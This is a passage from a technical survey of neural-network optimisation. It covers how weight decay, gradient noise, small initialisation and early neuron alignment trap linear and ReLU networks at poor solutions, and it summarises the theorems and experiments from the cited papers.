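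For L = 3 and Γ = 1, the limits on γ are 0.472 and 0.397. With ten layers, they are 0.290 and 0.101. Between the two limits, the global minimum of the penalised loss is at zero, and a network that keeps its weights is in a spurious minimum. Both states are stable under gradient flow over a range of γ, so the outcome depends on the network's history. If γ rises slowly during training, the three-layer network keeps its nonzero solution until γ reaches 0.472. A network already at zero stays there however far γ falls, as long as γ remains positive.

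### Why zero is a minimum at any width

The result also holds for networks with more than one weight per layer. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) studies linear networks of any depth and width with one output, weight decay and random noise on the hidden neurons, such as dropout (which switches neurons off at random during training).

For one hidden layer, they proved that zero is the global minimum if and only if

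Γ² ≤ γ_u γ_w

where γ_u and γ_w are the penalties on the two layers. The reason is visible in the second-order terms of the loss near zero. With output weights of norm a and hidden weights of norm b, the data can lower the loss by at most Γab, while the penalty raises it by ½γ_u a² + ½γ_w b². The penalty outweighs the data for every a and b exactly when Γ² is below γ_uγ_w. With equal penalties, this is the chain's condition Γ ≤ γ. Neither the width nor the dropout noise enters it.

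With two or more hidden layers (L ≥ 3), the point where all weights are zero is a local minimum for any data, any width and any γ > 0. Without the penalty, the squared loss is a polynomial in the weights with terms only of order 0, L and 2L. Each second derivative lowers the order by two, so every remaining term still contains at least one weight and vanishes at zero. The Hessian at zero therefore comes only from the penalty and equals γ times the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all positive.

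Earlier theorems showing that deep linear networks have no bad local minima assume there is no weight decay, and their conclusion can fail under an arbitrarily small penalty. Adding biases doesn't change this if the inputs and targets have mean zero.

### Do standard initial weights start inside the trap?

A local minimum matters only if training starts in its basin. Ziyin and colleagues estimated the basin's size from below by asking how close to zero another solution can lie. For a network of width m, they showed that the individual weights of any non-zero solution have a typical size of at least

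(1/m) · (γ/Γ)^(1/(L−2))

At width one, this equals the chain's threshold. Standard rules such as He initialization start the weights at a typical size of about 1/√m. For L = 3, such a start lies inside the estimated radius when Γ < γ/√m. They concluded that common initialization methods can leave a network stuck when the signal is weak, as in predicting financial prices.

The formulas of Ladewig and colleagues cast doubt on this step. Without dropout noise and with inputs of variance one, a three-layer linear network has a non-zero minimum only if γ < 0.472·Γ^(4/3). A network can meet both this condition and the condition for being stuck only if Γ exceeds about 9.5·m^(3/2), or about 1,700 at width 32. For any ordinary signal, a network that meets the condition for being stuck therefore has no non-zero minimum to reach. It ends at zero because the penalty is too strong for the data, and a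 larger α would not help.

The same ambiguity affects the experiment that Ziyin and colleagues ran. They drew 1,000 five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, made the targets a linear function of them, and varied Γ by rescaling that function. They trained ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of width 32, initialized with He's rule, for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Below a certain signal strength both networks ended at zero, while a linear regression improved on the zero function for every Γ > 0. The regression shows that the data contain something to learn, but not that a three-layer network with this penalty had a solution better than zero, because a single-layer model has no such threshold.

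In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) isolated the effect of initial scale by training the same network with two hidden layers from weights with standard deviation 0.3 and 0.01, at many values of γ. The small start tended to end at zero and the large start at a non-zero solution. Over a wide range of γ, one of the two runs ended at a minimum that was not global. The chain predicts this behaviour. Since the size of the trap depends on Γ, both papers recommend initialization methods that take the data into account, which neither Glorot's rule nor He's does.

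Standard initial weights can still lead to a real trap in a deep, narrow network because the product of the layers is usually small, as in Shamir's chain.

### Beyond linear networks with one output

With several outputs, a network can be trapped in some directions and not in others. Ladewig and colleagues showed that when the inputs' covariance and the input–output covariance share the same singular vectors, the loss splits into separate chain problems, one for each singular value of the input–output covariance. In each problem, the singular value takes the place of Γ. Their running example has singular values 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. With three layers, the formula above gives thresholds of γ = 0.44, 0.21 and 0.095 respectively, above which the penalty rules out the corresponding direction.

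Suppose γ = 0.05 and every layer starts with aligned singular values of 0.1. The thresholds for the three directions are about 0.053, 0.091 and 0.17, so the network learns the first two and loses the third. The loss falls part of the way and stops, and the weights end up at an ordinary size, so the failure does not look like a collapse to zero. When the covariances do not share singular vectors, no exact solution is known, but numerical examples behaved the same way.

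Tanh and other smooth activations are nearly linear for small inputs, and there is good evidence that the linear theory carries over to them. Ziyin and Ueda found a gradual transition to zero in tanh networks with one hidden layer and an abrupt one with two, as in linear networks. Ladewig and colleagues trained 20 tanh networks on Gaussian data, and the weights jumped at penalties close to those the linear theory predicts. In sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits, the theory held for strong penalties but failed below γ ≈ 0.02, where the layers' effective ranks diverged.

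ReLU has a kink at zero, so Ziyin and Ueda warned that their theory may not cover it. But proving that the trap exists does not require derivatives. In an L-layer ReLU network without biases, the output is at most a constant times ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the norm of all the weights. Fitting the data can lower the loss by at most a multiple of ‖θ‖^L, while the penalty raises it by (γ/2)‖θ‖². For L ≥ 3, the penalty is larger close enough to zero, so zero is a local minimum. Two-layer ReLU networks need a separate analysis.

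Residual connections can remove the trap. Consider a network with a first layer v, a last layer u, and between them a block with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a shortcut that passes the block's input on unchanged. The output is u(1 + w₂w₁)v·x. When all the weights are near zero, the largest term is uv·x, so the network leaves zero under the same condition as a two-layer chain, Γ > γ, however many such blocks it has. Trainable weights on the shortcuts bring the trap back, because each one adds a factor to the product of weights along the shortest path from input to output.

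In their largest experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network with residual connections and about 10 million weights, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with batches of 256 images. They repeated the training with increasing weight decay. When weight decay was large enough, accuracy dropped to 10%, which is what a model that ignores its input gets on ten equally common classes. Deep linear networks dropped in a similar way, but a linear regressor never did.

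In ResNet-18, the shortcuts have weights at the three points where the number of channels changes. Counting the first and last layers, the shortest path has five weight matrices, which is enough for a trap. But the theory does not cover batch normalisation, which the network uses and which makes a layer's output independent of the scale of its weights. The experiment also did not vary the initial scale. It shows that strong decay can wipe out what a deep network learns, but not whether the network had a better solution that it failed to reach.

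### Gradient noise can also pull weights to zero

In stochastic gradient descent, both the average step and its noise shrink as the weights approach zero, because the gradient of every example vanishes there. The noise then acts as repeated random multiplication, which tends to shrink a weight. If each step multiplies a weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the weight's expected value stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves 0.99 of the weight.

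Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, turned this into a condition. They studied sets of weights that stochastic gradient descent can never leave once it has entered them, whatever the batches. For a single weight θ for which zero is such a set, let ℒ″(0) be the curvature of the loss at zero and D(θ) the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Zero attracts nearby weights if

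ℒ″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and repels them if the sum is negative. The curvature itself may be negative. Enough noise can therefore hold training at a saddle or even at a maximum of the loss, with no weight decay at all.

For a single neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, trained with noisy labels, they derived a threshold on the signal. If the activation has slope one at zero, the neuron collapses when

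Γ < ηζ²/2

where ζ is the amplitude of the label noise. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, any signal below 0.05 is lost. Adding weight decay to the same calculation raises the threshold to γ + ηζ²/2.

The two mechanisms can trap different parts of a network. In a chain of L ≥ 3 layers that all have the same weight w, noise alone cannot hold the weights at zero, because near zero its inward pull is weaker than the data's outward pull. Relative to w, the noise's pull is of order w^(2L−4) and the data's is of order w^(L−2). But a single small neuron in a network whose other weights are of ordinary size behaves like a two-layer chain, since only its incoming and outgoing weights are small. Noise can therefore remove neurons one at a time from a deep network even when the network as a whole is far from zero.

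Chen and colleagues looked for this in two image networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with GELU in place of ReLU. They counted a neuron as vanished if its weight norm was below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as copies if their weights differed by no more than 10% of their norms. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects, which the ratio of learning rate to batch size does not explain. The conditions are also stricter for neurons with residual connections.

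This kind of collapse can improve the result. In a two-layer linear model, Chen and colleagues found that noise suppresses the directions with the weakest signal, which mostly encode errors in the training data. They trained the image networks at a learning rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before lowering it to 0.01. Longer periods at 0.1 gave higher final test accuracy and fewer independent neurons, even though the training loss had stopped improving long before.

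Noise can also remove some of the influence of the initial weights. Gradient flow keeps some quantities at their initial values, such as the difference in squared norm between neighbouring linear layers. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient noise drives such quantities towards a balance that does not depend on the starting point. In a matrix factorisation experiment, stochastic gradient descent ended near the predicted balance, while plain gradient descent from the same weights ended an order of magnitude away.

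Noise might free a network from the trap that weight decay creates. In the chain with Γ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the loss has to rise by only 0.0005 to leave the basin with three layers, but by 0.010 with four and 0.064 with six. Ziyin and Ueda started networks at zero and added Gaussian noise of constant strength to gradient descent, and the networks escaped. Unlike that noise, however, batch noise fades near zero. Ladewig and colleagues describe escapes through noise as possible but rare.

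### Removing the symmetry

In these examples, each state that attracts training is unchanged by a reflection of the weights. The function θ₁tanh(θ₂x) stays the same if both weights change sign, and this reflection leaves only the point θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 in place. Swapping two neurons is also a reflection, and it leaves the weights unchanged when the neurons are identical. Weight decay favours such states because projecting the weights onto them never increases the norm of the weights.

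Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, proposed a method called syre that takes one line of code. It adds a small fixed random vector θ₀ to the weights inside the loss and leaves the penalty unchanged:

ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²

This is equivalent to weight decay that pulls the network's weights towards a random point instead of zero. They proved that if the loss has countably many reflection symmetries, then with probability one the new loss has none. At a formerly symmetric state, the gradient now has a component of order γσ₀ that points away from that state, where σ₀ is the typical size of the entries of θ₀.

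The chain shows a limit of this guarantee. Suppose the penalty in the three-layer example, with γ = 0.1, pulls each weight towards 0.01 instead of 0. The network no longer has a stationary point at zero, but it has a stable one at 0.011, and every start below about 0.089 still converges to it. Breaking the exact symmetry in this way weakens the trap, but removes it only if the offset exceeds about 0.025.

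In experiments, syre helped most where collapse was severe. Four-layer networks trained on handwritten digits lost accuracy under strong decay or when the inputs were scaled down to weaken the signal, and their representations had low rank. With syre, the networks kept a higher rank and better accuracy. Ziyin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without labels and then fitted a linear classifier to the last layer's outputs. Syre raised accuracy from 22.2% to between 30.7% and 32.5% and reduced the share of near-zero eigenvalues in the representation from 70% to 0%. The layer below, which had not collapsed, reached 46.8% without syre and did not improve with it, so the collapse explains less than half of the gap between the layers.

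On a series of ten tasks made by shuffling the pixels of the digit images, an ordinary network gradually lost rank and accuracy, while a network with syre kept both. For ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10, small offsets made no significant difference over ten runs. This suggests that the method does little harm on that task, and that traps of this kind are not what limits a standard network there.

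Ziyin and Ueda proposed another remedy, changing the penalty to γ‖w‖^(L+1). Near zero, this penalty is smaller than the order-L term from the data, so zero is no longer a minimum. It is still a saddle, though, and they note that training takes a long time to leave it.

### Telling a trap from a plateau

Several measurements can separate the two cases.

The easiest way to tell a plateau from a trap is to track the norm of the weights, which grows on a plateau and shrinks in a trap. With three or more layers, trapped weights eventually halve every log 2/γ units of time, which is about 14,000 steps for weight decay γ = 0.0005 and learning rate η = 0.1. A loss that rises slightly before it drops suggests that the run is escaping from a real minimum. Ziyin and Ueda saw this rise in networks with two or more hidden layers, while with one hidden layer the loss only fell.

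The curvature at the end point gives a clearer answer, provided the Hessian includes the penalty. At the trap, all the Hessian's eigenvalues equal γ. A negative eigenvalue at a stationary point means a saddle, which gradient flow would eventually leave from almost any nearby point, although batch noise may still hold the weights there. Zero eigenvalues are less informative because they occur at degenerate saddles, but Ladewig and colleagues also found them at good minima, where rotating the hidden neurons leaves the output unchanged. The eigenvalues should be measured only once the gradient is close to zero, because negative curvature elsewhere doesn't mean the weights will escape the trap. In the three-layer example, the loss has negative curvature along the direction of equal growth when the weights are between 0.05 and 0.1, yet the weights still shrink to zero.

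If a restart from a larger α with the same γ reaches a lower total loss, including the penalty, then zero was not the global minimum. The first run may still have been on a plateau rather than trapped, since a larger start also shortens a plateau. If restarts at every scale collapse to zero, the penalty is probably too strong for the signal, and the remedy is a smaller γ.

Removing the decay tests whether it caused the problem, but the result depends on how long the decay has already acted. Without decay, the weights of the three-layer chain grow from 0.05 to 0.5 in 18 units of time. If decay with γ = 0.1 acts for the first 50 units, the weights shrink to 0.0007, and the chain needs about 1,500 more units to reach 0.5 once the decay is removed. After 100 units of decay, it needs about 220,000. A run that still looks stuck after the decay is removed may be escaping slowly because its weights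 had shrunk, so the test should restart from the original weights with γ = 0.

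## Proofs for two-layer ReLU networks: small starting weights that end at a poor solution

In the models above, a two-layer network leaves zero quickly unless weight decay outweighs the signal. A two-layer ReLU network can still get stuck permanently at a poor non-zero solution after leaving zero, even though other weights would fit the data exactly. This happens because the neurons turn towards a few shared directions while they are tiny, in the short period before the loss starts to fall.

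### How neurons turn before they grow

Take a network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

where wⱼ is the vector of incoming weights of neuron j and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. A constant 1 appended to every input does the work of a bias. All weights start at random with a size of about α/√m, so that the network as a whole starts at the same scale whatever its width. A neuron is active on a data point if w·x > 0, and otherwise it outputs zero there. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, its weights change as

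dw/dt = a·D, da/dt = w·D

D = (1/n) Σ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) xₖ

where the sum runs over the points on which the neuron is active.

While all the weights are tiny, f is close to zero and D is close to (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ, summed over the points where the neuron is active. This vector depends only on which points those are, not on time or the other neurons. Each neuron therefore moves through a fixed field that is constant across all directions in which it is active on the same points.

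The two equations give separate laws for a neuron's direction and its size. With u = w/a,

du/dt = D − (u·D)u, d(log|a|)/dt = u·D

Neither law depends on the initial scale α, so the direction turns at the same speed whatever α is, while the size grows exponentially from a starting value proportional to α.

Suppose that ‖D‖ = 1 and that a neuron has a > 0 and ‖w‖ = a, starts at a right angle to D, and stays active on the same points. After time t, the cosine of the angle between w and D is tanh(t), and the neuron has grown by a factor of cosh(t). At t = 3 the cosine is 0.995 and the neuron is ten times its starting size. A neuron that started at size 0.001 is then only 0.01 in size, and it reaches size 1 at t = 7.6. As in the two-layer chain, a smaller start increases the time to reach size 1 only logarithmically, and it does not change how long the neuron takes to turn toward D.

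The directions at which neurons arrive are the peaks and valleys of the function

G(w) = (1/n) Σ yₖ max(0, w·xₖ)

on the unit sphere. Neurons with a positive output weight climb G, and neurons with a negative one descend it. These end directions go by the name of extremal vectors. G is linear within each region where the set of active points stays the same, so a region holds at most one extremal vector, and most regions hold none. Studies that follow a whole training run on specific data usually count one or two in total. Some neurons become inactive on every data point along the way. They then receive no gradient and never move again.

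Hartmut Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018 for infinitely small starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved it for finite α. By time ε·log(1/α)/D_max, where D_max is the largest length of D over all directions and ε is any constant below 1/3, nearly every neuron either points along an extremal vector, up to an error that shrinks like a power of α, or is inactive on all the data. No output weight has grown by more than a factor α^(−2ε), so the network's output is still close to zero. How small α must be depends on the data but not on the width. The theorem assumes that G has no saddle points, because a neuron near a saddle of G can turn arbitrarily slowly.

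Stochastic gradient descent produces the same order of events. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) simulates a network with 1,000 hidden neurons trained on one example at a time. Each neuron first turned towards one of two directions, depending on the sign of its output weight, while the loss barely changed. The loss fell quickly only as the alignment improved. In further runs with 20-dimensional inputs and widths of 4, 16 and 64, the initial weights predicted each neuron's final share of the solution.

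### A three-point example

Boursier and Flammarion's main example of a failure has only three data points, a low one between two high ones. An instance that meets their conditions has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons fit it exactly, since

max(0, 0.1 − x) + max(0, x)/0.9

gives 1, 0.1 and 1 at the three inputs.

With the constant appended, the inputs are the vectors (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1). Any two have a positive inner product, so a neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on one input turns towards being active on the others too. The only extremal vector is (1/3) Σ yₖxₖ = (0, 0.7). A neuron that points this way gives the same output for every input.

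Training from a small α then goes through three phases:

1. Every neuron that has a positive output weight and starts active on at least one point turns towards (0, 1). Neurons with negative output weights shrink, and neurons that are inactive on all three points stay where they are.
2. The aligned neurons grow together and behave like a single neuron. If s is their combined output, then ds/dt = 2s(0.7 − s), which is the equation of the two-layer linear chain with Γ = 0.7 and s in place of w². After the chain's logarithmic wait near zero, the output rises to 0.7. The loss falls from 0.335 to 0.09.
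3. The network settles at the constant function 0.7, which is the least-squares line for these points. The convergence is exponential, by a version of the PL inequality that holds only near this spurious point.

When the data are less symmetric, the neurons turn again while they grow, and most of the technical work in the proof is controlling the turning and the growth at the same time.

At the end, the errors y − f are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. They cancel for every neuron that is active on all three points, so these neurons receive no gradient. A neuron with a positive output weight that is active only on the left point would still grow and lower the loss, but phase 1 has turned all such neurons so that they are no longer active only there. A neuron with a negative output weight can lower the function at the middle point only by also lowering it at one or both outer points, where it is already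 too low. The harm there at least cancels the gain, so growing such a neuron never lowers the loss.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that, at every width, gradient flow converges to a network whose outputs on the three points lie on the least-squares line if α is below a threshold that depends only on the data. The theorem still holds when the inputs and targets each vary by up to about 1/6, so a small change to the data does not prevent this outcome.

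They also ran gradient descent on three points outside that range, with inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125 and targets 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The network had 200,000 hidden neurons, with α = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001. After 2 million steps the weights had stopped moving. The network computed the least-squares line, and every neuron was active on either all the points or none of them. The line's loss on these points is 0.088, compared with 0.31 for a network that outputs zero.

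The end point can be a local minimum or a saddle, depending on the balance between the layers at the start. If each output weight is larger in magnitude than the length of its neuron's incoming weights, the end point is a local minimum. If the two are equal, some neurons may end exactly at zero. The end point is then a saddle, because a push in a good direction would make those neurons grow and lower the loss. Boursier and Flammarion used equal sizes in their simulation because finite steps seemed most likely to escape in that case, but the network remained stuck.

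### Why infinite width does not help

In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that gradient flow on an infinitely wide two-layer network reaches a global minimum under certain conditions. The three-point theorem seems to contradict this result, since it holds for any width at a fixed α and therefore also in the infinite-width limit.

Chizat and Bach's argument needs the network to have neurons in every direction, with both signs of the output weight, throughout training. Then, whenever the loss is above its minimum, some neuron points in a direction where growing would lower the loss. If the activation function is differentiable, a network that starts with neurons in every direction continues to have them in every direction, because neighbouring neurons move together and a continuous motion of the whole sphere of directions cannot open a gap.

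With ReLU and a finite dataset, the field D jumps wherever a neuron becomes active on another point, and this can separate neighbouring neurons. In the three-point example, a neuron with a positive output weight that is barely active on the left point turns to (0, 1), while its neighbour just across the boundary is inactive on all three points and does not move. The gap between them contains the directions that are active on only one or two of the points, and the network must have neurons in these directions later. With infinitely many data points the jumps smooth out, and Stephan Wojtowytsch proved in 2020 that ReLU networks then keep neurons in all directions.

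### Changes that remove the failure

Two changes to the set-up let the network fit the three points. One is to use leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of a slope of zero. Neurons that would be inactive under ReLU then move too, some of them arbitrarily slowly, so a very wide network still has neurons in every direction after the others have finished turning. But at any fixed width, a small enough α still leads to the least-squares line.

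The other change is to the balance between the layers. Gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant for each neuron, much as it does for neighbouring layers of a linear network. The theorem assumes that |a| is at least ‖w‖ at the start, which prevents a from changing sign. Without this assumption, some output weights change sign during the alignment, the network keeps neurons in every direction, and it reaches a global minimum on the three points. The standard rules draw the two layers' weights independently, so in practice some neurons violate the assumption.

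Unbalanced layers do not always help. Boursier and Flammarion trained a network from independent Gaussian weights in both layers on 40 inputs between −1 and 1, with targets from a function made of eight ReLU neurons. That function has two small bumps, and only neurons in a narrow range of directions can reproduce them. Training left no neurons in those directions, and the final network was equivalent to one with five neurons and lacked the bumps. This single run on one dataset shows that the failure can occur from such a start, but not how often.

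Boursier and Flammarion believe such failures are common when the number of data points n is large compared with the input dimension. They expect the number of extremal vectors to stop growing with n in that case, and a network whose neurons share only a few directions cannot fit many unrelated points. They also expect similar failures in classification but have not proved this.

These theorems cover only networks with two weight layers. In *Compressive Sensing*, a survey that connects sparse signal recovery with deep learning, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) count two-layer ReLU networks among the simplified models that theorists have begun to understand, and say that many fundamental questions are still open.

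### When the poor fit predicts better

In both of their examples, Boursier and Flammarion noticed that the final function looked like the best fit a smaller network could give. Whether this is a problem depends on why the data differ from that fit. The line is wrong if the low middle point of the three is a real feature of the problem, but if that point is a measurement error, the line may predict new points better than an exact fit would.

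In a follow-up, *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) assumed that the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. They proved that gradient flow converges to a nearly linear function, whatever the width, if α is at most of order 1/d for inputs of dimension d and the number of examples n is at least of order d³ log d. This function consists of two ReLU pieces, each the least-squares fit to the data on one side of the plane where the true function is zero. The network does not fit the noise, and its extra error on new data, beyond the unpredictable noise, shrinks like d/n. In the same setting, functions that fit the training data exactly have an extra error that does not vanish as n grows.

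More data have this effect because they simplify D, the field in which the neurons turn. As n grows, D approaches its average over the input distribution, with an error of order √(d·log n/n) that holds for all directions at once. For symmetric inputs and a linear target, the average field has only two extremal vectors, in opposite directions. With few data points in many dimensions, there can be far more. If the inputs are all orthogonal, the number grows like 2ⁿ, so the neurons end up spread over many directions and the network can fit every point.

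In one experiment, the outcome depended on the number of training examples. The network had 10,000 hidden neurons, five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and initial weights of variance 10⁻⁵/m, and was trained by stochastic gradient descent until it converged. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, it fitted the training data exactly and had a much higher test error than linear regression. With more examples, it no longer fitted the data exactly, and its test error was close to the noise level. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.9 with the least-squares direction. With 5,000 examples, 91% were above 0.9. A few neurons did not align and later fitted individual points, which lowered the training loss slightly below that of linear regression.

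Early alignment may not be the whole explanation. Other researchers have argued that gradient descent cannot settle at exact fits when the learning rate is large, because those fits are unstable. Boursier and Flammarion found that their networks failed to fit the data even at arbitrarily small learning rates, which this instability cannot explain. But they also saw similar behaviour with the smooth activation GELU, where the argument about lost directions does not apply. They leave open how much each mechanism contributes in larger models.

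### Weight decay: fitting the data at too high a norm

With weight decay, the network should also keep its weights as small as possible while fitting the data, and far fewer settings of the weights do both. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) determines how much extra width this requires.

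They divided the weight space of a two-layer ReLU network into regions. Within one region, each neuron is active on a fixed set of data points and its output weight has a fixed sign. They proved that, if the width is at least of order min(n^d, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor, almost every region contains a global minimum of the loss with weight decay and no spurious local minimum. Some global minimum needs at most n + 1 neurons, each with its own set of active points, and any region that includes all of these sets contains such a minimum. By the coupon collector argument, almost every region includes them all once the network has enough neurons.

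The number of combinations for one neuron is 4·Σ C(n−1, i), with i running from 0 to d − 1. For 20 data points in five dimensions, this is 20,144. Without weight decay, a width of order n/d, or about four for the same data, is enough to make regions with spurious stationary points rare. In experiments, the share of regions with a global minimum approached 100% only when the width passed the number of combinations. At smaller widths, few regions had a global minimum, although only about a tenth had a spurious local minimum.

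These results concern the loss surface, but training from small initial weights can fail even where that surface is favourable. Boursier and colleagues constructed datasets of d points in d ≥ 3 dimensions, labelled by a single linear function. If the initial scale α is small enough and the weight decay γ is small compared with a power of α, gradient flow ends at a network that computes a single ReLU neuron. This happens with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, a bound that rises with the width m. The network's mean squared error is at most γ² divided by a constant that depends on the data. But at any width of two or more it is not a global minimum of the loss with weight decay, because two neurons can fit the same labels with a smaller norm. The second neuron is inactive on one training point, so it can point in a direction that would cause an error there if it were active. Gradient flow doesn't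 find this solution because early alignment turns all the neurons in one direction, and weight decay cannot separate them again.

Their runs with five-dimensional inputs and width 100 show where the change happens. They used γ = 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of 0.01, for up to 100 million epochs, and repeated each setting five times. The mean squared error ended near 10⁻⁸ at every scale. The best solution has neurons in three directions, and the number of directions at the end depended on α, the standard deviation of the initial hidden weights:

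| α | Runs with three directions | Runs with two | Runs with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴ (0.063) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2⁻⁵ (0.031) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2⁻⁶ (0.016) | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Above this range the runs reached the global minimum, and below it they ended with a single direction and a larger norm. He's rule probably falls above the range, because at this width it makes the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights about as large as in these runs at α = 0.2.

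With large initial weights, the network fitted the data after about 1,000 epochs, but its hidden weights still pointed in many directions, and weight decay took about 10 million epochs to reduce these to the final few. With small initial weights, the network settled on a few directions within the first 1,000 epochs. A run of ordinary length would therefore produce a simpler network from the small start, even though the large start would eventually reach a lower penalised loss.

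If the inputs are all at right angles to each other, no initial scale helps. A neuron that starts inactive on a point can never become active on it, because the other points don't move its weights in that point's direction. A global minimum requires one neuron that is active on all the points with positive labels and another that is active on all those with negative labels, so the network must start with both. Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow misses the global minimum with probability at least 1 − m·2^(−k), where m is the number of neurons and k is the number of points in the larger group. With 50 positive labels, 50 negative labels and a million neurons, the chance of reaching the global minimum is less than one in a billion.

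In this case the network fits the data but does not reach the smallest norm. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes the early phase of training on such inputs without weight decay. The neurons align almost at once, and the network splits into one part that handles the positive labels and another that handles the negative ones. Boursier and colleagues point to a theorem that on the order of log n neurons are enough for an exact fit. It is unknown how much larger the final norm is than the minimum, but they think it may be only slightly larger.

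### Data on which a small start succeeds

Early alignment does no harm if the few directions it selects are enough for the task. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2024) proves this for binary classification with well-separated data, meaning that the inner product of any two inputs is positive if their labels match and negative if they differ. The number μ > 0 is the smallest absolute value of these inner products after the inputs are scaled to length one.

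On such data, a neuron with a positive output weight can only gain positive examples and lose negative ones. Its set of active points changes at most n times, and it ends up either active on exactly the positive examples or inactive on all examples. Min and colleagues showed that this takes time at most of order log(n)/√μ. The neurons with negative output weights do the same for the other class. From then on, each group acts as a linear network on its own class, and the loss falls to zero at a rate of 1/t. Each group needs only one live neuron, and if k neurons have a positive output weight, the probability that at least one of them ends up active on the positive examples is at least 1 − 2^(−k).

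The three points of the failing example would cause no difficulty here. Their targets and inner products are all positive, so a single direction is enough to get every sign right. The failure comes from the regression task, which requires fitting different values at the three points.

Min and colleagues' guarantee covers only extremely small starting weights. The scale must be at most of order (1/√m)·exp(−(n/√μ)·log n), so that the neurons align before they grow. With ten examples and μ = 0.25, the exponential alone is about 10⁻²⁰. Their experiment suggests this limit is far stricter than necessary. They trained a network with 50 neurons to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart, starting from weights with standard deviation 10⁻⁶. They first subtracted the average image, because raw pixel values are never negative, so no two raw images have a negative inner product. The neurons aligned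 within about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The alignment then weakened, perhaps because the centred images meet the separation condition only approximately.

### A failure under He's rule

A two-layer ReLU network can also end at a poor solution from standard initial weights. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) proves this for networks with a single input and biases that start at zero, as usual. Each hidden neuron computes max(0, wx + b), which has a kink at x = −b/w. With b = 0, all the kinks start at x = 0, so the initial function is a straight line on each side of zero. To fit curved data, gradient descent has to move some kinks in among the data points.

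Holzmüller and Steinwart's smallest example has six points: targets −1, 2, −1 at the inputs −3, −2, −1, and targets 1, −2, 1 at the inputs 1, 2, 3. The best straight line on each side is zero, which gives a loss of 1, although six neurons are enough to fit all the points exactly. They proved that if the learning rate is at most of order 1/m, where m is the width, then with a probability that approaches one as m grows, no kink ever reaches a data point and the loss never falls below 1. The probability of avoiding this failure shrinks at least as fast as m^(−p) for any p below 1/2.

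Gradient descent gets stuck because the slopes of the two lines adjust faster than the kinks move. Under He's rule, the output weights have variance 2/m and the hidden weights have variance 2, so changes to the output weights affect the function more. The slopes adjust at a rate proportional to m, while the lines' heights at zero, which depend on the biases, adjust at a rate that does not grow with m. If the best lines pass through the origin, as in the example, only the slopes need to change, so the network reaches the best lines and the gradient disappears before the kinks have moved far. Over the whole run, each hidden weight and bias moves by only about m^(−3/2).

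The theorem requires that no inputs lie close to zero and that the best-fit lines pass almost through the origin. Adding three suitable points to almost any one-dimensional dataset makes it meet these conditions. For suitable distributions, the failure persists even as the dataset and the width grow together.

This failure has little to do with a small α, but it resembles the three-point example in that the network lacks neurons in some directions. If the constant 1 is part of the input, a neuron with zero bias can only point left or right. Boursier and Flammarion's networks start with neurons in every direction and lose them, whereas Holzmüller and Steinwart's networks never have them. As a different remedy, Holzmüller and Steinwart suggest spreading the kinks at random over the range of the data and letting the hidden layer learn faster. Holzmüller had found the same failure in an earlier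 thesis, *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), in simulations with 16 to 2,048 neurons, including runs with stochastic gradient descent. Heuristic calculations and further simulations in the thesis indicate that a different scaling of the initial variances makes the failure unlikely.

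## Theorems that guarantee convergence from a given starting point

Every failure described so far involves weights where the gradient is zero or tiny while the loss is still high. A convergence theorem has to show that training from a given start avoids such points. Some theorems show this for a ball around the start, and others for all weights whose loss is already low. Two more theorems cover typical random starts, one for a very simple network and one for a broad family of architectures.

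### The PL inequality in a ball

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality compares the gradient with the loss. For a loss R that is never negative, it holds with constant a > 0 where

‖∇R(θ)‖² ≥ a · R(θ)

In a region where ‖∇R‖² ≥ aR for some constant a > 0, the gradient can vanish only at zero loss, so the region contains no spurious stationary points. Under gradient flow, dR/dt = −‖∇R‖² ≤ −aR, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−at).

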